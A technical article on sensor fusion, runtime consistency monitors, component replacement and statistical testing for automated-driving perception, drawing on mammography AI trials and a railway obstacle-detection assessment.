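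Paek and Kong trained their network on all seven possible combinations of camera, lidar and radar. The network converts each sensor's features into a common format and, for each patch of road, gives more weight to the sensors that currently supply usable data. On K-Radar, a dataset of drives that includes rain, fog and snow, the network reached an average precision of 87.2 per cent, 9.7 points above the previous best. But all three sensors still feed one detection stage, so having three working sensors does not help if that stage fails to recognize an overturned truck.

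### Settling disagreements between separate channels

With late fusion, the camera's list of objects stays intact if the lidar fails, but software has to reconcile the sensors' lists. It must first decide which entries refer to the same object, usually by pairing those that are closest together. If a sensor is 3 degrees out of alignment, an object 50 metres away appears 2.6 metres to the side, and the software can mistake one pedestrian for two.

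How the software should treat an object that appears in only one list depends on how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance of an obstacle at a certain spot, and that the two sensors err independently under given conditions. The camera detects 95 per cent of real obstacles there and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. If it reports an obstacle, the chance that the obstacle is real rises to 49 per cent. The lidar, which also has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, reports nothing. In clear air, where the lidar misses 5 per cent of obstacles, this lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. In dense fog, where it misses 80 per cent, the chance only falls to 44 per cent. A rule of always accepting the lidar's result would therefore be reasonable in clear air but dangerous in fog.

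A car needs a way to detect that a sensor has deteriorated. In *Evaluation of Novel Safety Concepts for Automotive Perception in Real-World Environments*, Stelzer, Strasser and colleagues drove a test vehicle from a parking area into bright sunlight, which disturbs sensors that measure distance with light. The system used its other sensors to recognize the condition, then fused the affected data only within a shortened range.

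In another demonstration, one of three distance sensors failed and a pedestrian disappeared from the data. The remaining two widened their fields of view, and the pedestrian reappeared in less detail. The system detected the failure because data stopped arriving. This method cannot detect a sensor that keeps sending wrong data. Stelzer and colleagues used short-range sensors as a stand-in for lidar and published no error rates, so their work shows that the adjustments are feasible but not how often they would succeed.

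Late fusion also discards weak evidence. If a pedestrian's detection score is just below the reporting threshold of both detectors, neither reports the pedestrian, whereas an early-fusion network could combine the two weak signals.

### Comparing channels during the drive

Separate object lists also let the car check one channel against another. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that does this as part of a "dependability cage". The monitor calculates a safety zone from the car's speed and steering angle and ignores objects outside that zone. It then compares the class, distance, width and height of each remaining object in the camera list with those in the lidar list. If an object has no match within set tolerances, the monitor reports an inconsistency, and the car should switch to a reduced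 form of operation. Aslam and colleagues left the design of that response to future work.

The monitor was tested on a stationary model car in three scenes. It correctly reported an inconsistency when only the lidar channel detected a dummy pedestrian inside the zone. This confirms the logic, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. The channels were also not fully independent, because both used the same type of detection network and took their distances from the lidar. A wrong distance could therefore appear in both lists and match perfectly.

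A mismatch between two lists does not show which of them is wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) address this with a diagnostic graph, which links each possible fault to the tests that could reveal it. They applied it to Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. Apollo produces separate lists of objects from camera, lidar and radar and a fourth from their fusion, which makes six pairs. For each pair, one test compares the number of objects, another checks whether positions differ by 2.5 metres or more, and a third compares the objects' classes. If lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the simplest explanation is a camera fault. The best version of the method uses recorded faults to learn how much weight to give each test.

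The learned method correctly judged 93 per cent of possible faults as present or absent. That figure overstates its performance because most faults are absent most of the time, and it found only 67 per cent of the faults that were present. A crude rule, which raised the alarm whenever any test failed, was better at judging whether anything was wrong at all. It was right in 89 per cent of cases, against 77 per cent for the learned method. The crude rule therefore seems better for deciding when to slow down, and the learned method more useful for finding out what to repair.

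Comparing two lists cannot reveal an error that both share. If camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, their lists still match. Aslam and colleagues' monitor treats two empty lists as consistent. Antonante and colleagues calculated that their graph could identify any five simultaneous faults with certainty if every test failed whenever either of its lists was wrong, but only three if a test could pass when both lists were wrong.

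A high detection rate can be misleading, as the earlier pair of channels with a correlation of 0.01 shows. Comparing the two channels reveals 99.5 per cent of the obstacles that at least one of them misses, but a car that brakes when either channel reports an obstacle already brakes for all of those. The comparison reveals none of the obstacles that both channels miss, which the car will hit. It is more useful as an early warning, because frequent mismatches can expose a deteriorating sensor that fusion would otherwise mask, while the other sensor still works.

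Antonante and colleagues' simulation of a deer on the road shows both the benefit and the limit of using different kinds of sensor. The radar detected the deer, but the camera and lidar channels did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car, at 8.4 m/s, could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The two remaining channels both indicated a clear road, so the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. A car that responded only while the alarm was active might have started to brake and then released the brakes. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor gave 7.5 seconds' warning on average and no false alarms.

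### Whether conflicting sensors make a car less safe

Some supporters of camera-only driving argue that adding other kinds of sensor reduces safety, because the software has to choose between conflicting readings and may choose wrongly. It might brake for an object that radar falsely detected, or ignore a real obstacle that only one sensor detected. Tesla, the best-known company to rely on cameras, removed radar from its cars in 2021, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*.

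Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, disagrees. According to the French article *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, he holds that camera-only systems reach their safety limit well before they can drive without a human driver. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) made the most direct measurements in *RAF*. They took two lidar-radar fusion detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and added a camera in two ways. The first was ordinary fusion, in which they trained the whole network together. The second used an extra component that estimated how reliable each part of the image was and suppressed the unreliable parts. They tested both on K-Radar, where real snow, rain or fog had obscured some of the camera images. The table gives the average precision for cars.

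| Detector | Camera image | Lidar and radar | Camera added, ordinary fusion | Camera added, reliability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Clear | 77.0% | 81.5% | 80.4% |
| L4DR | Partly obscured | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.1% |
| L4DR | Fully obscured | 59.0% | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF | Clear | 68.8% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| 3D-LRF | Partly obscured | 73.0% | 68.8% | 74.5% |
| 3D-LRF | Fully obscured | 38.8% | 25.4% | 38.4% |

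A bad sensor can make a fused detector worse. With a fully obscured camera and ordinary fusion, 3D-LRF lost a third of its score. The reliability estimate prevented almost all of this loss, so the harm came from the way the network combined the sensors. The estimate needed explicit training on recordings that the researchers labelled as clear, partly obscured or fully obscured. When a network learned its own reliability weights without those labels, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4 per cent.

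The result also gives little support to camera-only driving, because the camera did the harm. No objects were visible in the fully obscured images, so a car with only that camera could not have seen any. Adding lidar, by contrast, raised the score of CRN, a detector that uses camera and radar, from 41.5 to 66.4 per cent, with gains in all seven kinds of weather.

Comparisons between kinds of weather are less trustworthy. CRN with all three sensors scored 87 per cent in fog and 71 per cent in normal weather, presumably because the foggy drives had easier traffic. The reliability estimate may also work less well on unfamiliar problems. For example, an estimate trained to recognize snow on a lens might not recognize smoke. Only nine of the 58 recordings had a fully obscured camera, and *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many evaluations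 in this field use the same types of weather for training and testing.

Sensors can also conflict when they are misaligned. Essl and colleagues increased the offset between camera and lidar in three steps, and BEVFusion's combined score fell from 0.70 to 0.58, 0.49 and then 0.42. It scored 0.54 with the camera removed, so a badly aligned camera may be worse than none. The comparison is rough because a shifted lidar would misplace objects even on its own.

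The more plausible objection to extra sensors is that they cause needless braking, which none of these experiments measures. If any sensor can trigger the brakes, each additional one brings its own false alarms, and average precision does not separate false alarms from misses. The experiments also do not include Tesla's software, which may extract far more information from its cameras than the research networks do.

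Even so, Lambert reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, named hard-to-see pets as a reason for limiting the company's robotaxis at night. Lidar should help because it does not need daylight, though a small animal with dark fur returns few points. Only a test with both sensors could show how much lidar helps. Leaving out a sensor prevents disagreements between sensors, but it does not correct the errors that those disagreements would have exposed. In the deer simulation, for example, the camera alone would have given no alarm.

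## Trials in which one component replaces another

A test on recorded images can show whether a new perception component makes fewer errors on average than the one it replaces, but the new component may still fail in cases that the old one handled. A better score on images also doesn't guarantee better driving. Researchers have studied both problems in the laboratory, and they have tested replacements in breast cancer screening on tens of thousands of women.

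### New errors in a better model

A negative flip is an image that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the opposite, an old error that the new model corrects. The negative flip rate is

NFR = negative flips / all test images

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured this rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In one update, they replaced the 18-layer network ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50. The table converts their percentages into counts for 10,000 images.

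| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 6,487 | 489 | 6,976 |
| Old model wrong | 928 | 2,096 | 3,024 |
| Total | 7,415 | 2,585 | 10,000 |

The new model corrects 928 of the old model's errors and adds 489 new ones, a net reduction of 439. These two counts can't be worked out from the models' accuracy figures alone.

If the two models' errors were independent, the replacement would cause about 1,800 negative flips. The actual number is far lower because the models fail on many of the same images. This overlap would make them a poor redundant pair, but it makes ResNet-50 a more predictable replacement. Every error the new model makes is either a negative flip or an error the old model also made, so at a given error rate, fewer flips mean more shared errors.

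An update can cause negative flips, which are images the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, even when overall accuracy doesn't improve. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice from different random starting values. Both versions were wrong on about 30 per cent of images, but 6.4 per cent of all images were negative flips. Any retraining can therefore change which objects a detector misses.

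To reduce negative flips, the researchers trained the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, giving six times as much weight to training images that the old network had classified correctly. In the ResNet-50 update, this cut negative flips from 489 to 290 per 10,000 images. But total errors rose by 47 because imitation also preserved old mistakes, and the new network corrected only 682 of them instead of 928. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks both before and after the update reduced negative flips to 1.6 per cent of images without this loss of accuracy, but required 16 times as much computation.

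The ordinary update is better than the one with imitation when measured against a safety bound, because it makes fewer errors in total. Flips matter more when people or other software have adapted to the old component's weaknesses. Drivers who know that their car brakes poorly for cyclists at night can compensate, but they can't anticipate a new weakness. Flips also limit how far the old component's record applies to its replacement.

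Retraining can also introduce new failures in redundant sets. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that retraining improved an ensemble's accuracy and reduced its misses and false alarms on average, but that new failures appeared within the ensemble on previously correct inputs. Engineers who retrain one channel should therefore measure the set's joint failures again. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar loss of robustness, in which an updated network is vulnerable on inputs that its predecessor handled.

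### Flips in detectors and mammography software

For an object detector, a negative flip is a real object that it found before a change and misses afterwards. Changing a setting can have some of the effects of replacing a component. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted negative flips in detectors that search forest pictures for whatever an operator names. They kept the networks the same and changed only the list of named objects. One detector, GLIP, had an average precision for people of 48.6 per cent when the operator asked for "person" and 58.7 per cent for "person" and "gloves". Another, OmDet-Turbo, scored 53.2 per cent both for "person" alone and for "person" and "bag". Even when the averages are equal, a detector may find some people with one query and miss them with the other, so Kim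 and colleagues also count flips person by person. A third detector, OWLv2, processes each named object separately, and its score for people stayed at 58.0 per cent whatever else the operator asked for.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a commercial mammography program, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The program rates each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. The table shows how many cancers received a 10. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between two screenings, after the earlier one failed to find them.

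| | Top score, old version | Top score, new version | Gained top score | Lost top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version was clearly better for cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but it gave lower scores to 11 that the old version had rated 10. In three of those, both radiologists had seen at least intermediate signs of cancer. The totals for interval cancers barely differ, although 47 of the 200 moved into or out of the top group. Of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, the new version gave the top score to 963 and the old version to 774. Some of the new version's gain may therefore come with more false alarms.

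### Different detectors in the same driving software

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) measured how a detector's errors affect driving. They tested 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator, keeping the tracking, planning and steering software the same. The detectors came from eight designs, each saved after 36 and after 72 hours of training. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic.

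The researchers counted collisions and calculated CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They correlated these results with several detection scores. Two of the detection scores measure how far the path the car plans from its detections deviates from the path it would plan if it knew every object's true position. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

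| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes score (also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average deviation of the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Deviation at the end of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The path deviations predicted driving less well than average precision did, even though they exclude errors that make no difference to the plan. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but weakened its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route.

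Calculating the detection scores took about four minutes per detector and the driving test took three days, so a score that predicts driving would save a lot of time. But these correlations probably overstate how well a score predicts the effect of a replacement. The researchers calculated each detector's scores from its own drives, whereas an engineer choosing a new detector may only have recordings made with the old one. Half of the detectors were only half trained, which widened the range of quality, and a score that distinguishes poor detectors from good ones may not distinguish between two good ones. With 16 detectors, the difference between 0.85 and 0.80 could easily be due to chance. Schreier and colleagues also note that they used only one planner, and that others might depend on different information about the objects.

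*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), an earlier study of end-to-end driving models, reports a much weaker link. The average squared difference between a model's commands and an expert's was very weakly correlated with how well the model drove. A model can have a low average difference and still give one wrong command at a junction.

Perception is harder to replace in an end-to-end system than in modular software, where an entry such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead" means the same to the planner whichever detector produced it. The later layers of an end-to-end system receive internal values whose meaning depends on how the perception network was trained, so an update can leave those layers mismatched with their input. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three ways to fix this: retraining the later layers from scratch, continuing their training from where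 it stopped, or leaving them unchanged and inserting a small "stitching" layer that converts the new values into the old format. Retraining the later layers replaces much more than the perception component, so earlier tests of the car's planning no longer apply.

### Training a detector on the consequences of its errors

Ordinary training penalizes a missed car in the next street as much as a missed car straight ahead. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a simulated car's behaviour to decide which errors should count. It sets four rules for the whole vehicle: avoid collisions, keep enough distance, do not brake without need, and keep moving when the road is clear. Each rule produces a violation score. For a collision, the score is the square of the car's speed, because impact energy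 also grows with the square of speed.

In each training run, the detector processes a camera image, a fixed controller accelerates or brakes in response, and the CARLA simulator calculates what happens next. If a wrong detection contributes to a violation, the training procedure replaces it with the correct one, which gets more weight for more severe violations. Fan and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the controller breaks none of the rules when all detections are correct, so they could attribute violations to the detector.

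The same pre-trained detector was retrained separately with a reward for correct detections, with the rules, and with both. Training was only in clear weather, and the test used a different map. "Relevant objects" in the table are those in the car's own lane travelling in the same direction.

| Retraining | Total violations, clear | Total violations, fog | Accuracy on relevant objects, clear | Accuracy on relevant objects, fog |
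|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections only | 106 | 479 | 54% | 25% |
| Rules only | 76 | 129 | 84% | 63% |
| Both | 102 | 164 | 78% | 69% |

The detector trained with the rules alone produced the fewest violations in both clear weather and fog, and its advantage was larger in fog. In clear weather, it was 58 per cent accurate on other objects, against 66 per cent for the detector trained on correct detections. A test that mostly contained such objects could therefore rank the safer detector lower.

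However, a road user outside the lane can enter it a moment later. A detector that has learned to concentrate on its own lane may be slow to find a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb, and the controller in this experiment ignored pedestrians until they were in the lane. The rules also depend on how one controller responds to errors, so different errors could be dangerous with a new controller. The rollouts used for training total only about 17 minutes of simulated driving, and Fan and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between repetitions. The experiment supports the idea of training on consequences but is weak evidence for the size of the gain.

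### Replacing one of two radiologists

Trials in breast cancer screening can use real cases. In Sweden, two radiologists independently examine each mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further examination. The first stage works like the any-channel rule, and the discussion removes many of its false alarms.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and a commercial program examined each woman's mammograms. None of the three had access to the others' assessments, and if any of them flagged a woman, her case was discussed. Because the researchers knew which readers had flagged each woman, they could calculate how many cancers each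 combination of readers would have found.

| Readers | Women flagged | Healthy women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the program | 4,972 | 1,295 | 261 |
| The program alone | 3,162 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the program | 6,002 | 1,447 | 269 |

When the program replaced the second radiologist, it found 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged but missed eight that only the second radiologist had flagged. On its own, the program found only four fewer cancers than the two radiologists, but it missed 23 that they had flagged and found the same 19 that they had not.

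This paired design is very efficient because only the cases on which the readers disagree contribute to the difference between their results. The ratio of cancers found, 261 to 250, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.09. If the researchers had compared two separate groups of 55,581 women each and found the same numbers, the interval would have been about 0.88 to 1.24, because chance would also have affected how many women in each group had cancer.

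The program increased the number of flagged women by 21 per cent, but after discussion slightly fewer women were recalled than with two radiologists. The radiologists in the discussion could see whether a flag came from the program or a colleague. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a later analysis suggests that they relied less on the program's flags than on a colleague's, and may have recalled too few of the women it flagged. The trial therefore measured the combined performance of the program and the radiologists who checked its flags. The radiologists also saw the program's output in every discussion, so even the figures for two radiologists do not exactly represent normal practice.

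These figures exclude cancers that all three readers missed, because only women with a suspicious finding were examined further. Longer follow-up could reveal such cancers but not which combination of readers leads to fewer of them, because every woman received the same combined screening. Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that the hospital has used one radiologist with the program since June 2023 and recommends continuous monitoring.

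### A margin as a safety bound

ScreenTrustCAD was a non-inferiority trial. In such a trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new arrangement may be and accept it only if the entire confidence interval is better than that limit. Dembrower and colleagues allowed a 15 per cent reduction in cancers found, so the lower end of the interval had to be above 0.85, and it was 1.00.

An ordinary test for a difference would be a poor safeguard, because a small trial may have too little data to find a significant difference, and a careless reader could take that result as evidence of equal safety. In a non-inferiority trial, too little data produces a wide confidence interval, which is likely to cross the margin, and the new component then fails the trial.

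The margin is a safety bound set relative to the old component rather than to a target for the whole system. The 15 per cent came from an earlier study in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists were 15 per cent less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter, so women already faced a difference of that size depending on who examined their images. This is a reasonable basis for a margin, but it assumes that existing practice is acceptable. Losses can also accumulate over repeated replacements. If each of three successive replacements finds 15 per cent fewer cancers than its predecessor, the last finds only 61 per cent as many as the original component. Engineers should therefore compare each new component with a fixed bound as well as with its immediate predecessor.

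*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a comparison of an AI program with the first human reader on 115,973 cases, using a stricter margin of 5 per cent. The program found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the reader found 7.54, but the program would also have recalled 6.5 per cent of women instead of 5.5 per cent. A margin that applied only to missed cancers would not limit the increase in recalls.

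### The Swedish randomised trial

To find out whether a new arrangement leaves more cancers undetected, researchers have to screen separate groups and follow them. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers did this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

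Two radiologists examined every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, the program Transpara first scored the mammograms and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. According to Larsen and colleagues, one radiologist then examined mammograms with a score of 1 to 9, and two examined those with a score of 10. The program therefore replaced the second radiologist only for women at lower risk. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that this reduced the number of readings by 44.3 per cent in interim results from 80,033 women.

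| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, for which the margin was a 20 per cent increase, or a bound of about 2.1 per 1,000 women given the control group's rate. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the new arrangement narrowly passed. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, about 88 each, the upper limit of the confidence interval would have been roughly 1.35 and the new arrangement would have failed.

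ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12 per cent reduction in later diagnoses. The trial doesn't establish a reduction, because the interval also includes an increase of up to 18 per cent. It does provide good evidence that any increase is smaller than the margin.

Sensitivity is a less direct measure of benefit than the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while the numbers of interval cancers were about 82 and 93. Screening with AI thus found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next round. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, but detecting them still raised sensitivity.

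MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results appeared. Hospitals that install version 2.1 are relying on a trial of an earlier version, and Larsen and colleagues' comparison suggests that the two versions assess some cancers differently.

### Why fatal crashes are harder to study

A car maker could easily randomise by sending a software update to half of its cars, but observing enough events would be difficult. MASAI observed about 175 interval cancers and passed its non-inferiority test partly because the new arrangement happened to have fewer of them. If two perception components were equally safe, a trial would need about 940 fatal crashes to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 20 per cent increase in such crashes.

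Suppose there is one fatal crash per 100 million km and each car covers 15,000 km a year. The trial would then need 94 billion km, or more than six million cars for a year, with no other change to the software. It could still fail to detect a serious deterioration. If perception failures caused one in ten fatal crashes, doubling those failures would raise total fatal crashes by only 10 per cent, which is within the margin.

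Engineers can use the paired design by running the new detector in the background while the old one controls the car. People can then label the recordings on which the two disagree, much as biopsies settled the disagreements in Stockholm. This requires far fewer kilometres of driving but, like any comparison of two channels, does not reveal obstacles that both miss. It also cannot show how the car would have behaved if the new detector had controlled it.

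A randomised trial could instead use a more common outcome, such as hard braking or minor collisions. This would require fewer cars but would help only if the common outcome rises and falls with fatal crashes. In MASAI, the more common outcome improved by 76 cancers and the more important one by 11, a difference that could be due to chance.

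## How much testing a redundant set needs

To show that a redundant set meets its safety bound, an engineer can test the complete set, or test each channel alone and calculate how often the channels fail together. Testing the channels alone takes far fewer demands, but the calculation depends on the correlation between their failures, which also takes data to measure.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails on a proportion p of demands. The chance that it gets through N independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To show that a component is better than a bound p, an engineer chooses N so large that a component exactly at the bound would get through with a probability of at most α, for example 5 per cent:

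(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so taking logarithms gives

N ≥ −ln(α) / p

For 95 per cent confidence, the component needs about 3/p demands without a failure, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A bound of one missed obstacle in 100,000 therefore requires a test with 300,000 obstacles and no misses. For 99.99 per cent confidence, the factor rises from 3 to 9.2. A test can also allow for failures. At 95 per cent confidence, allowing one requires 4.7/p demands and allowing two requires 6.3/p. But the engineer has to set the number of allowed failures before the test, because extending it after each failure until the result looks good makes the component seem safer than it is.

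A sound component can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the bound, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3/p demands without a failure. If the rate is a tenth of the bound, the chance is 74 per cent.

A component that passes a test at 95 per cent confidence can be less than 95 per cent likely to meet the bound. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which only one in five of the systems tested meets its target. If half of the good systems pass and the bad ones only just miss the target, nearly 30 per cent of the systems that pass are bad.

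The rule also requires the test demands to be a representative sample of the operating domain. In a region where it snows 5 per cent of the time, 5 per cent of the test hours must be in snow.

### One system, or two tested separately

Gottschalk and colleagues applied the rule to fatal accidents in Germany, where people drove about 250 million km for each death in 2019. They then estimated how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that a car's perception is safe enough. The table follows their most favourable case.

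| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance per death with human drivers | 250 million km |
| One labelled frame every 10 metres | 25 billion frames |
| Zero-failure rule at 95 per cent confidence (× 3) | 75 billion frames |
| Car must be ten times safer than human drivers (× 10) | 750 billion frames |
| Perception may cause only half of the permitted deaths (× 2) | 1.5 trillion frames |

At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling would cost more than €1.1 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. The last two factors in the table are the researchers' own choices. A car that only had to match human drivers would need a tenth as many frames, and counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the number by another factor of about 100. With both changes, the test would still need 1.5 billion frames. Under the least favourable assumptions, it would need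 23,000 trillion.

Two redundant subsystems could greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In the favourable case, the car is allowed one fatal perception failure in 5 billion km, a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. If either subsystem can trigger the brakes and the two fail independently, the allowed failure probability for each is the square root of that, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per kilometre, or one failure in 71,000 km. Both test results have to be right, so each test needs 97.5 per cent confidence, which raises the factor from 3 to 3.7. Each subsystem then has to cover about 261,000 km without a failure, which takes 26 million frames per subsystem and 52 million for both.

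This figure depends on which failures count as simultaneous. The calculation treats each kilometre as one trial, so two failures in the same kilometre count as simultaneous. If each frame were a trial, the total would be only 5 million. The choice of trial makes no difference for a single system, but for a redundant set an engineer has to justify it by how long a dangerous failure lasts.

Correlated failures eliminate most of the reduction in testing. At a correlation of 0.01, the probability of a joint failure is about a hundredth of each subsystem's failure probability, so each subsystem must fail no more than once in 50 million km. The two tests then need roughly 37 billion frames, about 700 times as many as under independence and only 40 times fewer than for the single system.

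Berk and colleagues found the same sensitivity for three sensors with a majority vote and a target of one dangerous error in 10 million hours. Their Bayesian calculation, which starts with almost no assumptions about the error rate, gives a factor of 1.9, compared with 3 under the zero-failure rule. The value for a correlation of 0.01 is an estimate from the formula for correlated failures.

| Correlation between sensors | Error-free test hours for each sensor |
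|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | about 580,000 |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

A maker could drive 40 hours in a week, but those hours count as evidence only if someone has shown that the sensors fail independently. Berk and colleagues expected that showing this would require additional test drives, but they did not work out how many.

### Proving that the correlation is low

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data such a proof would take for two subsystems. To get by with something like 52 million frames, the correlation has to be about as small as each subsystem's failure probability, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N trials scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. To rule out a correlation above √p, where p is the bound for the whole system, the test needs

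N ≥ z² / p

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution that depends on the confidence. For the two-sided 95 per cent interval in their derivation, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84, which leads to 1.9 trillion frames. The paper prints 2.7 for z², which belongs to a one-sided interval and gives about 1.4 trillion. Either way, proving the low correlation takes about as much data as the 1.5 trillion frames for testing the whole system directly.

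A simple count gives the same result without the normal distribution, which is a rough approximation when failures are this rare. If either subsystem can trigger the brakes, the set fails exactly when both fail, so measuring how often both fail is the same as testing the set.

Settling for a correlation of 0.01 doesn't help. An engineer would need to show that subsystem B shares fewer than one in 100 of subsystem A's failures. By the zero-failure rule, that takes 300 failures of A, none shared by B. But A can fail only once in 50 million km, so 300 failures take 15 billion km, or 1.5 trillion frames.

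Dependence is much cheaper to detect between channels that fail often. The usual tool is the chi-squared test, which sorts demands by whether both channels failed, only one did, or neither, and compares the counts with those expected under independence. For two channels, the test statistic is

χ² = N × ρ²

where ρ is the measured correlation, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Gottschalk and colleagues ran this test on their pairs of image classifiers, and it rejected independence for every pair.

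A pair that passes the test may still be dependent. With 5,000 demands, a measured correlation of 0.01 gives a χ² of 0.5, which is far from significant. A correlation that small reaches significance only after about 38,000 demands, or more if the channels fail so rarely that joint failures hardly occur. An assessor should therefore ask for an upper limit on the correlation, since a finding of "no significant dependence" does not include one.

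### Six camera channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) are much more hopeful in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They argue that cameras alone can keep undetected obstacles below 10⁻⁷ per hour on driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They accept this limit, which is ten times less strict than the highest level for signalling equipment, on the grounds that a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

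Their design has three modules with two channels each. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, and each has its own camera, processor and power supply. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. The train brakes if any module reports an obstacle, so it fails to brake only when all three modules miss one. The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of faults that can make a module report a clear track when an obstacle is there.
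2. Test each channel for kinds of obstacle that it systematically misses.
3. Test whether the two channels of a module fail independently.
4. Build a Markov model of the module and calculate the probability that it misses an obstacle.
5. Combine three modules and calculate the rate of undetected obstacles for the train.

No detector went through these tests. The researchers took error rates from the literature, which suggested to them that neither type of channel could yet get below a 2 per cent miss rate, and used 4 per cent for both. A module then misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles. They assume two demands a day, each an obstacle or a stretch of degraded images, which gives

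(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is about 300 times better than the target. A single module would have a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times worse than the target. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not follow from its own values.)

The test for systematic misses uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. With 100 equally common kinds, it takes about 520 draws on average. Here the coupons are pictures of obstacles on the track, and two pictures are of the same kind if a channel processes them in the same way. For conventional software, this means the program follows the same path for both. For a network, it means one picture can be gradually changed into the other without the network's output changing along the way.

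Testers draw pictures until every known kind has appeared, and repeat the process many times. They then assume there is one more kind, which the channel always misses, and calculate how many more draws would almost certainly include an example of it. If none appears in that many draws, they conclude that they know all the kinds.

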